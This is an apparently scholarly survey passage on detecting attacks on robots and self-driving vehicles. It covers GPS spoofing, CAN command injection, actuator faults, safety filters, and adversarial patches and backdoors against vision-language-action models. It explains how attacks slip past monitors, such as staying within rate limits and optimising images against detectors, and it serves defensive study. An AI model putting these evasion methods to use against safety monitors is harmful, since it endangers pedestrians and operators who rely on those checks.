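Self-driving cars combine several sensors to find their position, which might limit the harm that a false signal from one sensor can do. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that was carrying taxi passengers in China. The software combines satellite positions, lidar and an inertial unit in a Kalman filter, with an average error of 5.4 cm. This design was typical, as 14 of 18 recent papers on fused localisation that the researchers surveyed also used a Kalman filter.

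The results partly support the idea. Shen and colleagues first calculated the furthest a satellite spoofer could shift the position estimate at different moments of a recorded drive. In 71 per cent of cases the shift was less than 50 cm, while pushing a car off the road required more than 90 cm. In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially and exceeded two metres. The false satellite position came to dominate the estimate, and the filter then rejected the other sensors' readings. They call this a *take-over effect*.

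Suppose the delivery robot's filter combines satellite fixes with lidar positions accurate to 5 cm, and rejects any measurement more than 1.96 standard deviations from the prediction. The filter's own uncertainty is normally about 3 cm. A false satellite fix just inside the limit moves the estimate by 2 cm, and the next lidar position corrects part of that error.

After a stretch with few recognisable walls, the uncertainty might be 15 cm. The filter then accepts a satellite fix up to 35 cm from its estimate, and a false fix at that distance moves the estimate by 25 cm. Accepting the fix also lowers the uncertainty to 8 cm, which reduces the limit for the lidar to 18 cm. The next lidar position is correct, but the filter discards it because it is 25 cm from the estimate.

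In the experiments, such moments depended on sensor noise and algorithm errors, so an attacker could not choose them in advance. The researchers therefore designed an attack that waits for them, and tested it on six recorded drives. When the attack could last two minutes, it pushed the position off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 per cent, within 35 seconds on average. Those figures use the best attack settings for each drive. With settings an attacker could find beforehand, success rates averaged 84.2 and 80.7 per cent, still far too high for a defence to be adequate.

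Engineers set the filter's rejection test to keep out bad measurements, not to detect attacks. Its usual threshold, a chi-square value of 3.841 (1.96 standard deviations), rejects one ordinary measurement in 20. At ten measurements a second, that is 1,800 rejections an hour without any attack. The tight limit suits the filter because discarding a good measurement does it little harm. But so many false alarms would make the test useless for detecting attacks, and during a take-over it flags the genuine sensor.

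A monitor therefore has to compare the satellite and lidar positions directly, before the filter combines them, because the gap between them is visible whichever one the filter weights more heavily. Apollo's perception module would not have caught a position error, because it detected obstacles and the car depended on the localisation software to stay on the road.

### What a drone's movement reveals

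A neural network can also learn to recognise spoofing from how a vehicle moves, without access to the radio signal. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a test of this by Alegbeleye, Kim and colleagues at East Texas A&M University. They used records of 96 real drone flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing attacks. Some attacks sent the drone a single false location, and others sent false coordinates that changed over time. The models used only how fast the drone moved, in what direction and for how long, with no GPS-related attributes.

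The researchers compared eight models and set aside 22 whole flights for testing, because neighbouring readings from one flight are so alike that a model could otherwise score well by remembering the flight. The best models had already been trained on large collections of other time-based data. One of them, Chronos, used only ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct.

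That score is hard to convert into a time between false alarms. If normal sequences made up half the test set and half the errors, the model would misclassify 2.5 per cent of normal sequences, or 90 an hour at one check a second. *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), an earlier thesis from the same university, reports up to 98.9 per cent with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent. At one check a second, that still allows up to 36 false alarms an hour. Applying a CUSUM to the model's output could make false alarms rarer, but only if the model's mistakes do not come in long runs.

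The number of separate attacks also matters more than the number of readings. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a detector on recordings from a real vehicle, the largest of which contains 62,042 measurements. The set used to measure detection delay has 405 measurements under attack, but they come from only two attacks, so the paper treats its delays as illustrative. The East Texas study has many more attacks, but its models have so far processed only recorded flights, in which an alarm could not change what the drone did next.

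## Abnormal actuator commands

Even when every sensor reading is genuine, a robot can do harm if the wrong command reaches its motors. Suppose the delivery robot should be driving straight along the pavement, but its front wheels turn 10 degrees towards the kerb. A bystander cannot tell which of three causes is behind the swerve:

- An *altered command*: the controller sent 0 degrees, and an intruder on the internal network changed it to 10.
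- An *actuator failure*: the steering unit received 0 degrees but stuck at 10, because of wear or because someone jammed it.
- A *misled model*: a sticker in front of the camera deceived the AI model, so the controller really did send 10 degrees and the steering unit carried it out.

A monitor can separate these causes if it has the command at both ends of the wire and the angle that the wheels reached.

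| Cause | Command sent | Command received | Angle reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered command | 0° | 10° | 10° |
| Actuator failure | 0° | 0° | 10° |
| Misled model | 10° | 10° | 10° |

With a misled model all three values agree, so comparing them reveals nothing. Detecting the danger then requires a check on what the command will do to the robot's surroundings. No single check covers every cause:

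| Check | Altered command | Actuator failure | Misled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Yes, if the attacker lacks the key | No | No |
| Message timing | Only extra or missing messages | No | No |
| Command limits | Only outside the limits | No | Only outside the limits |
| Command sent against motion achieved | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety filter | Only if it runs after the alteration | No | Yes, for the harms it calculates |

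### Authentication and timing on the internal network

CAN, the shared wiring in most vehicles, neither authenticates nor encrypts messages, and it broadcasts each one to every control unit, as *GUARD-CAN* (2025) explains. A steering unit therefore accepts any message with the right identifier. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) lists steering, braking and acceleration among the functions an intruder can control this way. Walking robots can have the same weakness. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites a disclosed flaw in a Ghost Robotics control protocol. The protocol lacks authentication, so an attacker can take over commands without breaking any encryption.

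To authenticate a message, the sender calculates a short code from the command, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old command. A standard CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, so the code must be short. A random guess at a 3-byte code succeeds once in 16.8 million attempts. At 100 guesses a second, a successful guess takes nearly two days on average, and the stream of rejected messages would reveal the intruder long before then.

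A valid authentication code proves only that the sender had the key. An intruder who takes over the controller also has the key, and commands from a misled model still carry valid codes. An attacker can also alter a command after the receiver has checked it, while it passes from the software to the motor.

A monitor can check the timing of commands without a cryptographic key. If the controller sends a steering command every 10 milliseconds, the monitor should count ten in a tenth of a second. An intruder who adds forged commands at the same rate raises the count to 20, and one who blocks the genuine commands leaves a gap. In a *masquerade* attack, the intruder blocks each genuine command and sends a forged one on schedule, so the count stays at ten. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) describes such attacks as "timing-opaque". Detecting them requires analysing the message contents or the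 physical signal on the wire, whose voltages rarely match exactly between two control units.

### Limits on size, rate and combination

A limit on size might reject any steering angle above 30 degrees. A limit on rate restricts how fast the angle may change. For example, if the limit is 60 degrees a second and there are 100 commands a second, each command may differ from the last by at most 0.6 degrees. A forged jump from 0 to 10 degrees exceeds this limit, but an attacker can stay within it by spreading the change over 17 commands.

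Some commands are dangerous only in combination. At 1 m/s, 30 degrees of steering gives the delivery robot a sideways acceleration of 1.1 m/s². At 3 m/s, the same angle would give 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity, which could tip the robot over. The steering limit should therefore depend on speed.

Limits on actuator commands are simple and hard to fool, but used alone they permit many harmful commands, because they must allow everything the machine does in normal work. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) gives peak joint speeds below 10 radians a second for everyday reaching and suggests limits of at least 20 radians a second for a humanoid's shoulder and elbow. At 20 radians a second, the hand on a straight 60 cm arm moves at 12 m/s.

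The delivery robot can cause an accident with far less than that. If it steers two degrees towards the kerb for three and a half seconds, it crosses the half-metre gap and reaches the kerb, yet it steers more sharply than that whenever it goes round a litter bin. Driving straight ahead at normal speed is also within every limit, even when a pedestrian is in the way. Whether a command is harmful depends on the surroundings and on the commands before and after it, which a fixed limit does not take into account.

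### Comparing the command with the result

The residual tests described earlier compare a machine's measured motion with the motion predicted from its commands. To detect an altered command, the monitor has to use the command the controller sent, rather than the one the actuator received. For example, an attacker might change a steering command from 0 to 10 degrees, which makes the vehicle turn at 20 degrees a second. If the monitor uses the sent command, it predicts no turn, and the residual is 20 degrees a second. If it uses the received command, its prediction matches the gyroscope reading, and the residual is zero. Running both comparisons distinguishes an altered command from an actuator failure, because only the failure causes a residual in both.

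A robot's motion can look normal when its controller is compensating for a problem. *NeuralActuator* (2026) restricted one joint of a robot with rubber bands and sent the joint the same position commands as before. The joint followed a similar path but drew more current.

A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so the delivery robot could use current in the same way. Suppose a dragging brake holds the robot back with 20 newtons of force. The controller increases the torque to keep the robot moving at 1 m/s, so the current rises while the speed stays the same. Climbing a 3-degree slope has the same effect on a 40 kg robot, so the monitor must first subtract the slope's effect, using the inertial unit to measure the slope.

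The current measurement also has to be independent of the software under attack. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) notes that attackers can make an industrial robot produce defective parts while its logs appear normal. With a separate current sensor or an outside camera, the monitor does not have to rely on those logs.

*Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025) used only motor torque to monitor a robot that moves a platform with cables. Over 14 experiments, the method detected every anomaly within a second and classified 95.4 per cent of normal conditions correctly. The anomalies were not designed attacks, and the platform was at rest, when normal torque should vary little. Even so, checking once a second at that error rate would raise about 166 false alarms an hour.

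### Is the heading sensor or the steering command false?

Suppose the controller commands straight ahead and the gyroscope shows a left turn of 20 degrees a second. The measured turning rate $\omega$ is

$$\omega = c\,(u + a_u) + a_s$$

where $u$ is the commanded steering angle, $a_u$ is an attacker's change to it, $a_s$ is a false addition to the gyroscope reading, and $c$ is the turning rate per degree of steering, about 2 degrees a second at 1 m/s. With $u = 0$, a false steering command of 10 degrees explains the reading, and so does a false gyroscope signal of 20 degrees a second. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the monitor needs a second sensor.

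| Second sensor | If the gyroscope is false | If the steering command is false |
|---|---|---|
| Angle sensor on the steering | 0° | 10° to the left |
| Wheel speeds (wheels 40 cm apart) | Equal | Right wheel 14 cm/s faster |
| Lidar scan of the walls | Walls keep their direction | Walls rotate by 20° a second |
| Satellite position after 1 second | On course | 26 cm to the left |

The satellite receiver is the weakest of these, because 26 cm is less than three standard deviations of its noise. The predictions also hold only while the controller commands 0 degrees, and it will soon steer right to correct the apparent left turn. If the gyroscope reading is false, the robot then actually turns right, and the second sensor measures that turn. The monitor must therefore compare the second sensor's reading with the latest command rather than with a straight path.

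If an attacker also falsifies the second sensor to match the first, the defender again cannot tell a sensor attack from an actuator attack. *Koopman Operator-based Detection-Isolation of Cyberattack* (2024), a study of electric vehicle charging, derives a condition under which the two attacks produce the same output. A passer-by who shoves the robot can also make a genuine steering command look false. The lidar confirms that the robot is turning, so the gyroscope reading is correct, but only the angle sensor on the steering can show whether a shove or a false command caused the turn.

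Sandberg and Teixeira (2016), in *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability*, give a counting rule like the earlier one for false sensors, but include false commands. An attack is *identifiable* if no other attack could have produced the same measurements. For each signal $i$, the *security index* $\alpha_i$ is the smallest number of signals, including $i$, that an attacker must falsify to remain undetectable. If the attacker can falsify up to $q$ signals, then

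- undetectable attacks on signal $i$ exist if and only if $q \ge \alpha_i$;
- every attack is identifiable if and only if $q < \alpha_i/2$ for all $i$.

The rule covers attacks that do not fade over time. With only the steering command and the gyroscope, an attacker has to falsify both to hide a turn, so both indices are 2. The monitor can always detect an attacker limited to one signal, but it cannot identify which signal is false, because 1 is not less than 2/2. Adding a lidar raises the indices to 3, and the monitor can then identify the false signal because 1 is less than 3/2.

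These figures do not account for disturbances. If an unknown shove could also turn the robot and the steering has no angle sensor, the index of the steering command falls to 1, because a shove could produce everything the other sensors measure.

Worn parts can also make an actuator behave abnormally. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) gives conditions on a machine's equations under which an engineer can design a residual that responds to an actuator fault but not to an attack.

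### RIDS on a small wheeled robot

Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, gave an early demonstration of separating the two kinds of attack on a real robot. Their detector, RIDS (robot intrusion detection system), runs several hypotheses side by side. Each hypothesis assumes that one sensor, the reference, is clean and that the others may be false. In every control cycle it works as follows:

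1. Predict the robot's new state from the planned command. Any difference from the reference sensor gives an estimate of how the command was altered.
2. Repeat the prediction with the corrected command.
3. Adjust the predicted state using the reference sensor.
4. Compare the result with the remaining sensors. Any difference gives an estimate of how they were falsified.

A hypothesis that relies on a sensor with false readings usually leaves a discrepancy that no altered command can explain. RIDS selects the hypothesis with the smallest discrepancy relative to the expected noise and applies chi-square tests to that hypothesis's estimates. It raises a sensor alarm after two positive tests in a row and an actuator alarm after three positive tests out of six, so that a single bump does not trigger an alarm.

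The researchers tested RIDS on a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, with wheel sensors, a lidar and an indoor positioning system. They ran 20 experiments, 11 with attacks and 9 without. RIDS identified the right target in every attack scenario, including some in which two of the three sensors gave false readings. The average false-positive rate was 0.86 per cent and the false-negative rate 0.97 per cent. RIDS took an average of 0.35 seconds to detect sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds to detect actuator attacks, although the paper's abstract gives an average delay within 0.40 seconds for each attack.

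The altered commands were large. One attack changed each wheel's speed by 6,000 units when the normal speed was 7,000. To avoid detection, an attacker had to keep the change below 900 units, which is still 13 per cent of normal speed. Guo and colleagues expect the controller to correct for changes that small. The Khepera also moved at only 5 cm a second, so it covered 3 cm during the average delay in detecting actuator attacks, while the delivery robot would cover 61 cm in that time.

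At ten checks a second, a false-positive rate of 0.86 per cent would mean about 310 false positives an hour. Ordinary driving might produce fewer, because most of RIDS's errors occurred just after an attack began or ended, as a result of the delay built into its alarm rules. The 2026 survey of quadrupeds reports weaker results for residual tests in general, with chi-square tests typically detecting 35 to 75 per cent of attacks on robots at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

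RIDS appears to be an exception to the rule that a monitor can identify false sensors only when they are a minority, because the previous state and the planned command provide extra evidence. For example, a false position that jumps 7 cm sideways cannot result from any command to the wheels. But if the readings from two false sensors together match a turn that the wheels could have made, RIDS may treat those sensors as clean. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that under such *mimicry attacks* RIDS would still raise an alarm but might identify the wrong signals.

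RIDS classes both a jammed wheel and an altered wheel command as actuator attacks and does not distinguish either from a fault. It also assumes the planner is trustworthy, so it does not cover cases where the model has been misled.

### Three points of attack on a surgical arm

Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, measured how small a manipulation such comparisons can detect. They added artificial attacks to recordings of RAVEN II, a research robot for surgery, at three points: the arm's desired position, the torque sent to a motor, and the joint position that the robot reports. One comparison checked the reported motion against the motor torque, and another checked the reported position against the desired one.

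The researchers looked for the smallest movement of the tool's tip at which a comparison reached an AUROC of 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one.

| Comparison | Desired position altered | Motor torque altered | Reported position altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque and reported motion | Not detected | Not detected if the log records the altered torque | 0.81 mm |
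| Desired and reported position | 2.85 mm | 0.53 mm | 1.35 mm |

The weakest result is for an altered desired position, at nearly three times the 1 mm that the researchers consider clinically acceptable. The arm follows the false target, so the desired and reported positions differ only briefly. A more precise arm follows it faster, which makes the attack harder to detect. Keeping the operator's original command for comparison should help, for the same reason that the delivery robot's monitor needs the angle the controller sent.

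A neural network trained on joint positions and torques detected a sudden 0.14 mm jump in the reported position, but detected a gradual change only if it reached 1.30 mm within the network's window of about a quarter of a second. A false drift slower than 0.77 degrees a second therefore stays below the detection limit in every window, but could add up to more than 7 degrees in ten seconds.

None of these figures includes a limit on false alarms. The network makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so a false positive rate of one in a thousand would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. When the researchers set a limit on alarms, they found no usable threshold for any of the attack patterns they tried on the reported position. The recordings also came from a human-controlled arm, so the results may differ for an arm controlled by an AI model.

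### Can the robot still stop?

When a model has been misled, its command is authentic and the motors carry it out correctly. A *safety filter* therefore ignores where the command came from and calculates what it would do. The engineer defines a function $h$ of the machine's state that is zero or positive as long as the machine can still avoid harm. The filter accepts a command only if it meets the control-barrier condition, here in its simplest form:

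$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\gamma h, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

The margin $h$ may shrink, but it must do so more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. If the proposed command breaks this condition, the filter replaces the command with the nearest one that meets it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how to build $h$ from an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

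Suppose the delivery robot drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $D$ and can brake at up to $a_{\max}$. Its margin is the distance left over after full braking:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}}$$

If the controller commands an acceleration $u$, then $\dot h = -v - vu/a_{\max}$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le a_{\max}\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

A robot moving at $v = 1$ m/s with $a_{\max} = 2$ m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. At 1.25 m from the obstacle, $h$ is 1 m, so with $\gamma = 1$ per second the robot may keep its speed but not accelerate. At 0.75 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 0.25 m it must brake fully. A command to continue straight ahead at 1 m/s is within every fixed limit, but the filter overrides it as soon as the robot is closer than 1.25 m.

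The guarantee depends on the brakes working as assumed. If wear has halved their force, the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 0.7 m/s if it begins full braking 0.25 m away. Ames and colleagues note that noise and model errors can push a system out of its safe set, and that their condition then drives it back. That does not help a robot that is already too close to stop. The filter therefore needs the check that compares commands with achieved motion, which can confirm the braking force. The filter must also run close to the motors, because it cannot correct a command that an intruder alters after it has passed through the filter.

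Filters suit VLA models because they can work with the model's proposed actions without an explanation for them. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites several filters that correct a VLA model's actions during operation without changing the model. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) extends filtering to harms that are harder to express as a distance, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

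*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that the corrections can push a model away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations. For example, if the filter stops the delivery robot halfway through a turn, the next camera image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's next command may be worse.

A filter that checks only the current step can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that a series of requests that are each legitimate can lead a humanoid robot into a state where its filter can no longer prevent a collision.

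The filter also depends on an accurate value for $D$. If it takes the distance to a pedestrian from the same camera and perception model that the attacker has deceived, it calculates a large enough margin and allows the command. A lidar or ultrasonic sensor would give it a distance that a printed sticker does not change.

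## Adversarial inputs to perception and control models

When a sticker misleads a delivery robot's AI model, the robot still moves as commanded and the camera's image is accurate. The error arises inside the neural network, so a monitor has to look for signs of the attack in the image, the network's internal calculations, or a disagreement between the network's output and another measurement.

### Perturbations, patches and backdoors

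For a classifier $C$ and an image $x$, an adversarial perturbation produces a second image $x'$ such that

$$C(x') \neq C(x), \qquad d(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

Here $d$ measures how much two images differ, for example by the largest change to any pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the attacker may introduce. Researchers often test a limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3 per cent. People rarely notice such a change.

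Small changes are enough to fool a perception model because their effects add up across an image's many pixels. A very simple model might add up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and detect a pedestrian if the total is positive. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.03, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, can lower the total by 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and changes the total by about 0.03. In a real network, the attacker chooses the direction for each pixel by calculating the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the output.

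An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image, but the attacker can put anything there. It is the more practical attack on a robot because the attacker needs no access to the robot's internal data.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model, for example by adding altered examples to its training data. The model works normally until a *trigger*, such as a particular object or word, appears in its input. The trigger can look ordinary because the model has learned to respond to it.

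Spoofing a camera, for example by shining a laser into the lens, stops the image from showing the scene correctly. With a patch or a trigger object, the camera records the scene correctly but the model misinterprets the image. Changing pixels after capture is an intermediate case, since the camera records the scene correctly but the model receives an altered image.

### Attacks on vision-language-action models

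A VLA model turns a misread image directly into movement. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an openly available model, in the LIBERO simulator against seven adversarial patches and a "phantom robot", an image of a second robot arm added to the scene. The model completed 53 to 78 per cent of its tasks without an attack, depending on the task suite, and at most 10 per cent under each of the eight attacks.

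The patches, optimised on only one of LIBERO's four task suites, also worked on the other three. This makes it risky to build a robot on a public model. Even if a company fine-tunes the model on private data, a patch that an attacker develops on the public version has a good chance of working on the fine-tuned version.

A second model, π0, was harder to attack. Under two of the three patches tested on it, its task success rates were 53 to 97 per cent, compared with 85 to 95 per cent without an attack. The third patch, VLA-Hijack, reduced them to between 8 and 40 per cent.

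Models also differ in how well they tolerate small changes to the whole image. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked three VLA models with changes within the 8/255 limit. Task success fell from 93 to 50 per cent in a model that writes out a plan before acting, from 97 to 18 per cent in one that acts directly, and from 89 per cent to zero in one that repeatedly refines a hidden internal state.

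Strong random noise alone cut the third model's success to 15 per cent, while the other two stayed at 89 per cent or higher. A failing camera could therefore disable that model as effectively as an attacker. The test included only one model of each kind, so it cannot show whether the type of reasoning caused the difference.

### What detectors look for

Many detectors measure how far an image is from normal. A neural network converts an image into *features*, which are lists of numbers that describe its content. An engineer records the features of many ordinary images, calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores a new feature vector $z$ by

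$$D(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

This squared Mahalanobis distance is the chi-square statistic used earlier for residuals, applied to features. Deep kNN measures the distance to the nearest recorded features, so it does not assume a normal distribution. Both detectors can also raise an alarm at the first snowfall, because unfamiliar inputs can produce features far from the recorded ones even when nobody has tampered with them.

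*Feature squeezing* runs the model on the original image and on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours or a slight blur. An ordinary image gives nearly the same result both times, but a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may lose its effect in the copy. If the delivery robot's model places the kerb 0.9 m away in the original and 0.5 m away in the copy, the image is suspect. A large patch can still work after blurring, especially if the attacker designed it to work from several distances.

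Other detectors look for regions with unusual image statistics. Jedi measures entropy, or how unpredictable the pixel values are, and LGS (local gradients smoothing) measures how sharply brightness changes. ARMOR looks for regions that receive an abnormal share of the network's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the rest. These methods suit patches that look like coloured static. But gravel, leaves and posters also have high entropy and can cause false alarms, and an attacker can design a smoother patch to avoid detection.

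A monitor can also check whether the model's output makes sense over time and in the scene. A pedestrian detected in nine frames but not in the tenth has probably not left the pavement in a tenth of a second. The kerb should move through the image at a rate that matches the robot's speed. These checks work well against errors that flicker, but a steady false kerb that moves with the scene passes both. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a patch in the scene can stay effective across viewpoints and disrupt an entire run.

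### The case against detection

The argument that such detectors cannot withstand an adaptive attacker has four premises:

1. The detector bases its verdict on the same image that the attacker controls.
2. An attacker who knows the detector, or can train a similar one, can search for an image that both misleads the model and passes the detector.
3. Such images exist, and they look almost normal.
4. Better detectors will not change this, because a detector that withstood every such search would be nearly as hard to build as a model that nobody could mislead.

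The first premise is true of every detector in the previous section. Evidence for the second and third comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They used small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). In simplified form, their attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\bigl(\ell_{\text{model}}(x') + \ell_{\text{detector}}(x')\bigr)$$

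The first term keeps the change small. The other terms fall as the model's output approaches the wrong answer the attacker chose and as the detector's suspicion score drops. The constant $c$ balances these goals.

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than expected even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. For example, one that examined the network's inner layers caught 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of normal images.

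An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten that were tested. One detector caught 98.5 per cent of attacks on images of digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but none when the attacker took it into account. Evading it required changes to the image that were only 10 per cent larger on average. The attacker did not need the detector's exact parameters, because attacks built against a copy trained on different data succeeded against the original 98 per cent of the time.

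Some detectors had learned a quirk of the dataset rather than a property of attacks. One relied on the borders of the digit images, which are almost always black unless the image has been attacked. Another made attacks on digits visibly cruder but failed on the object images, scoring 80 per cent of the attacked ones as more normal than the originals.

The experiment used small images and early detectors, so it does not show on its own that every future detector will fail, but it does show that a failed attack is weak evidence of security. When the researchers first attacked a detector that adds randomness to the network, 60 per cent of their attacks were still detectable. This was because they had chosen a formula that was difficult to minimise, not because of the detector.

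The fourth premise rests on a proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021). A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$. Tramèr shows that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

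Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness steps, and an attacker alters an image by 4. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, that label is correct, because the change is less than 8.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within 4 steps of it for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original is among them.
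3. Use the label of the accepted image. That image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so its label is also correct.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust through computation alone. A claim that a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ should therefore be as surprising as a claim that a classifier is equally robust at $\epsilon/2$.

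By that standard, the claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors were too strong. For example, one detector was reported to have 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. This implied that a classifier could reach 75 per cent robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30 per cent at that distance.

The proof does not show that detection is impossible, and it does not cover patches. It requires a distance measure under which two changes combined are never larger than the sum of their sizes. Patch size fails this requirement because a single region covering one small patch in the top left corner of an image and another in the bottom right is nearly as large as the whole image. Printed patches are the most practical threat to robots, so for robots the fourth premise depends on the record of broken detectors rather than on a theorem.

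### What a second measurement changes

The first premise no longer holds if the monitor also uses a measurement that the image cannot affect. Suppose a sticker makes the delivery robot's perception model place the kerb 0.9 m away, while the lidar measures 0.5 m. If the difference between the two normally has a standard deviation of about 0.1 m, this 0.4 m gap is about four standard deviations. The attacker cannot change the lidar measurement by redesigning the printed pattern, however many times they try.

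Tramèr's construction still turns a robust detector that uses the image and the lidar into a robust classifier that uses both. But such a classifier would not be surprising, since the lidar alone can establish whether something is in the way. So for any quantity that the second sensor measures, the fact that a robust detector would yield a robust classifier is no longer a good reason to doubt the detector.

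An adversarial input still works if it affects only things that a comparison between sensors does not check. A lidar measures the shape of a road sign but cannot read it, so a patch that makes the camera's model read "stop" as "speed limit" causes no disagreement between the two sensors. The comparison also usually relies on a learned component, such as the network that finds the kerb in the image, and an attacker can look for a pattern that deceives the model in another way without affecting that component.

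### Checking where the model places its own arm

Robot arms have a second measurement built in. *Proprioception* is a robot's measurement of its own state, such as its joint angles, and a patch cannot change it. Wang and colleagues use it to check whether a VLA model's visual features place the robot where it really is. Their method has five steps:

1. Take points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D model. Use the measured joint angles to calculate where those points are in space, and the camera's calibration to calculate where they should appear in the image.
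2. Divide the image into the grid cells that the model's vision encoder already uses. The cells that contain a projected point form the expected robot region.
3. For each cell $k$, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of its features from typical robot features, $D_R$, and from typical background features, $D_B$. The cell's robot-likeness is $D_B - D_R$.
4. Convert these values into weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the most robot-like cells.
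5. Combine the weights with the distance $\delta_k$ from each cell to the nearest cell in the expected region, which is zero inside it:

$$D_{PV} = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\delta_k^2}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $D_{PV}$ exceeds a threshold. $D_{PV}$ is zero if all the weight is in the expected region. If a patch eight cells away attracts 30 per cent of the weight, the score is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 64}$, about 4.4 cells.

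The method depends on the researchers' finding that two kinds of attack both move weight away from the place where the joint angles predict the arm to be. Some patches created robot-like features where the patch was, even though the attacker had optimised them only to cause wrong actions. VLA-Hijack instead suppressed the features of the real arm.

The detector needs no examples of attacks and no extra training of the model. The researchers estimated the typical features from 1,000 clean frames per task suite. They compared the detector with five image-only detectors, using 280 clean and 280 attacked frames per suite for each attack. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four suites. Where there were several patches, it shows the lowest and highest averages.

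| Detector | OpenVLA, seven patches | OpenVLA, phantom robot | π0, three patches | π0, phantom robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-proprioceptive consistency | 0.990–0.999 | 0.974 | 0.986–0.998 | 0.950 |
| Deep kNN | 0.942–0.994 | 0.781 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.713 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.903–0.932 | 0.533 | 0.566–0.995 | 0.621 |
| Jedi | 0.929–0.984 | 0.501 | 0.931–0.985 | 0.497 |
| ARMOR | 0.829–0.959 | 0.509 | 0.439–0.921 | 0.477 |
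| LGS | 0.379–0.931 | 0.502 | 0.765–1.000 | 0.543 |

The methods differ most clearly on the phantom robot. It is in the wrong place but looks like an ordinary robot arm, so three of the image-only detectors perform at about chance level. The advantage is smaller on patches alone, where Deep kNN scores slightly higher on π0, possibly because patches optimised for that model have irregular patterns that are easy to recognise as unfamiliar.

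The researchers set the detector's threshold without using attack data. They added random noise patches to clean images and chose a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of the resulting images. The detector then caught 97.8 per cent of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8 per cent on π0, and wrongly flagged 1.7 and 0.9 per cent of clean frames, respectively. At ten checks a second, it would raise about 600 false alarms an hour on OpenVLA and over 300 on π0, which is far too many if each one stops the robot.

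This system responds more mildly to an alarm. The software calculates which cells outside the expected robot region contribute most to the score, then masks them one by one inside the vision encoder until the score falls below the threshold or the number of masked cells reaches a limit. The model then acts on what remains. False alarms seem to do little harm, because success on clean tasks stayed within three percentage points of the undefended rate.

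The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from at most 10 per cent to 40–75 per cent. It raised π0's success rate under VLA-Hijack from 8–40 per cent to 82–97 per cent.

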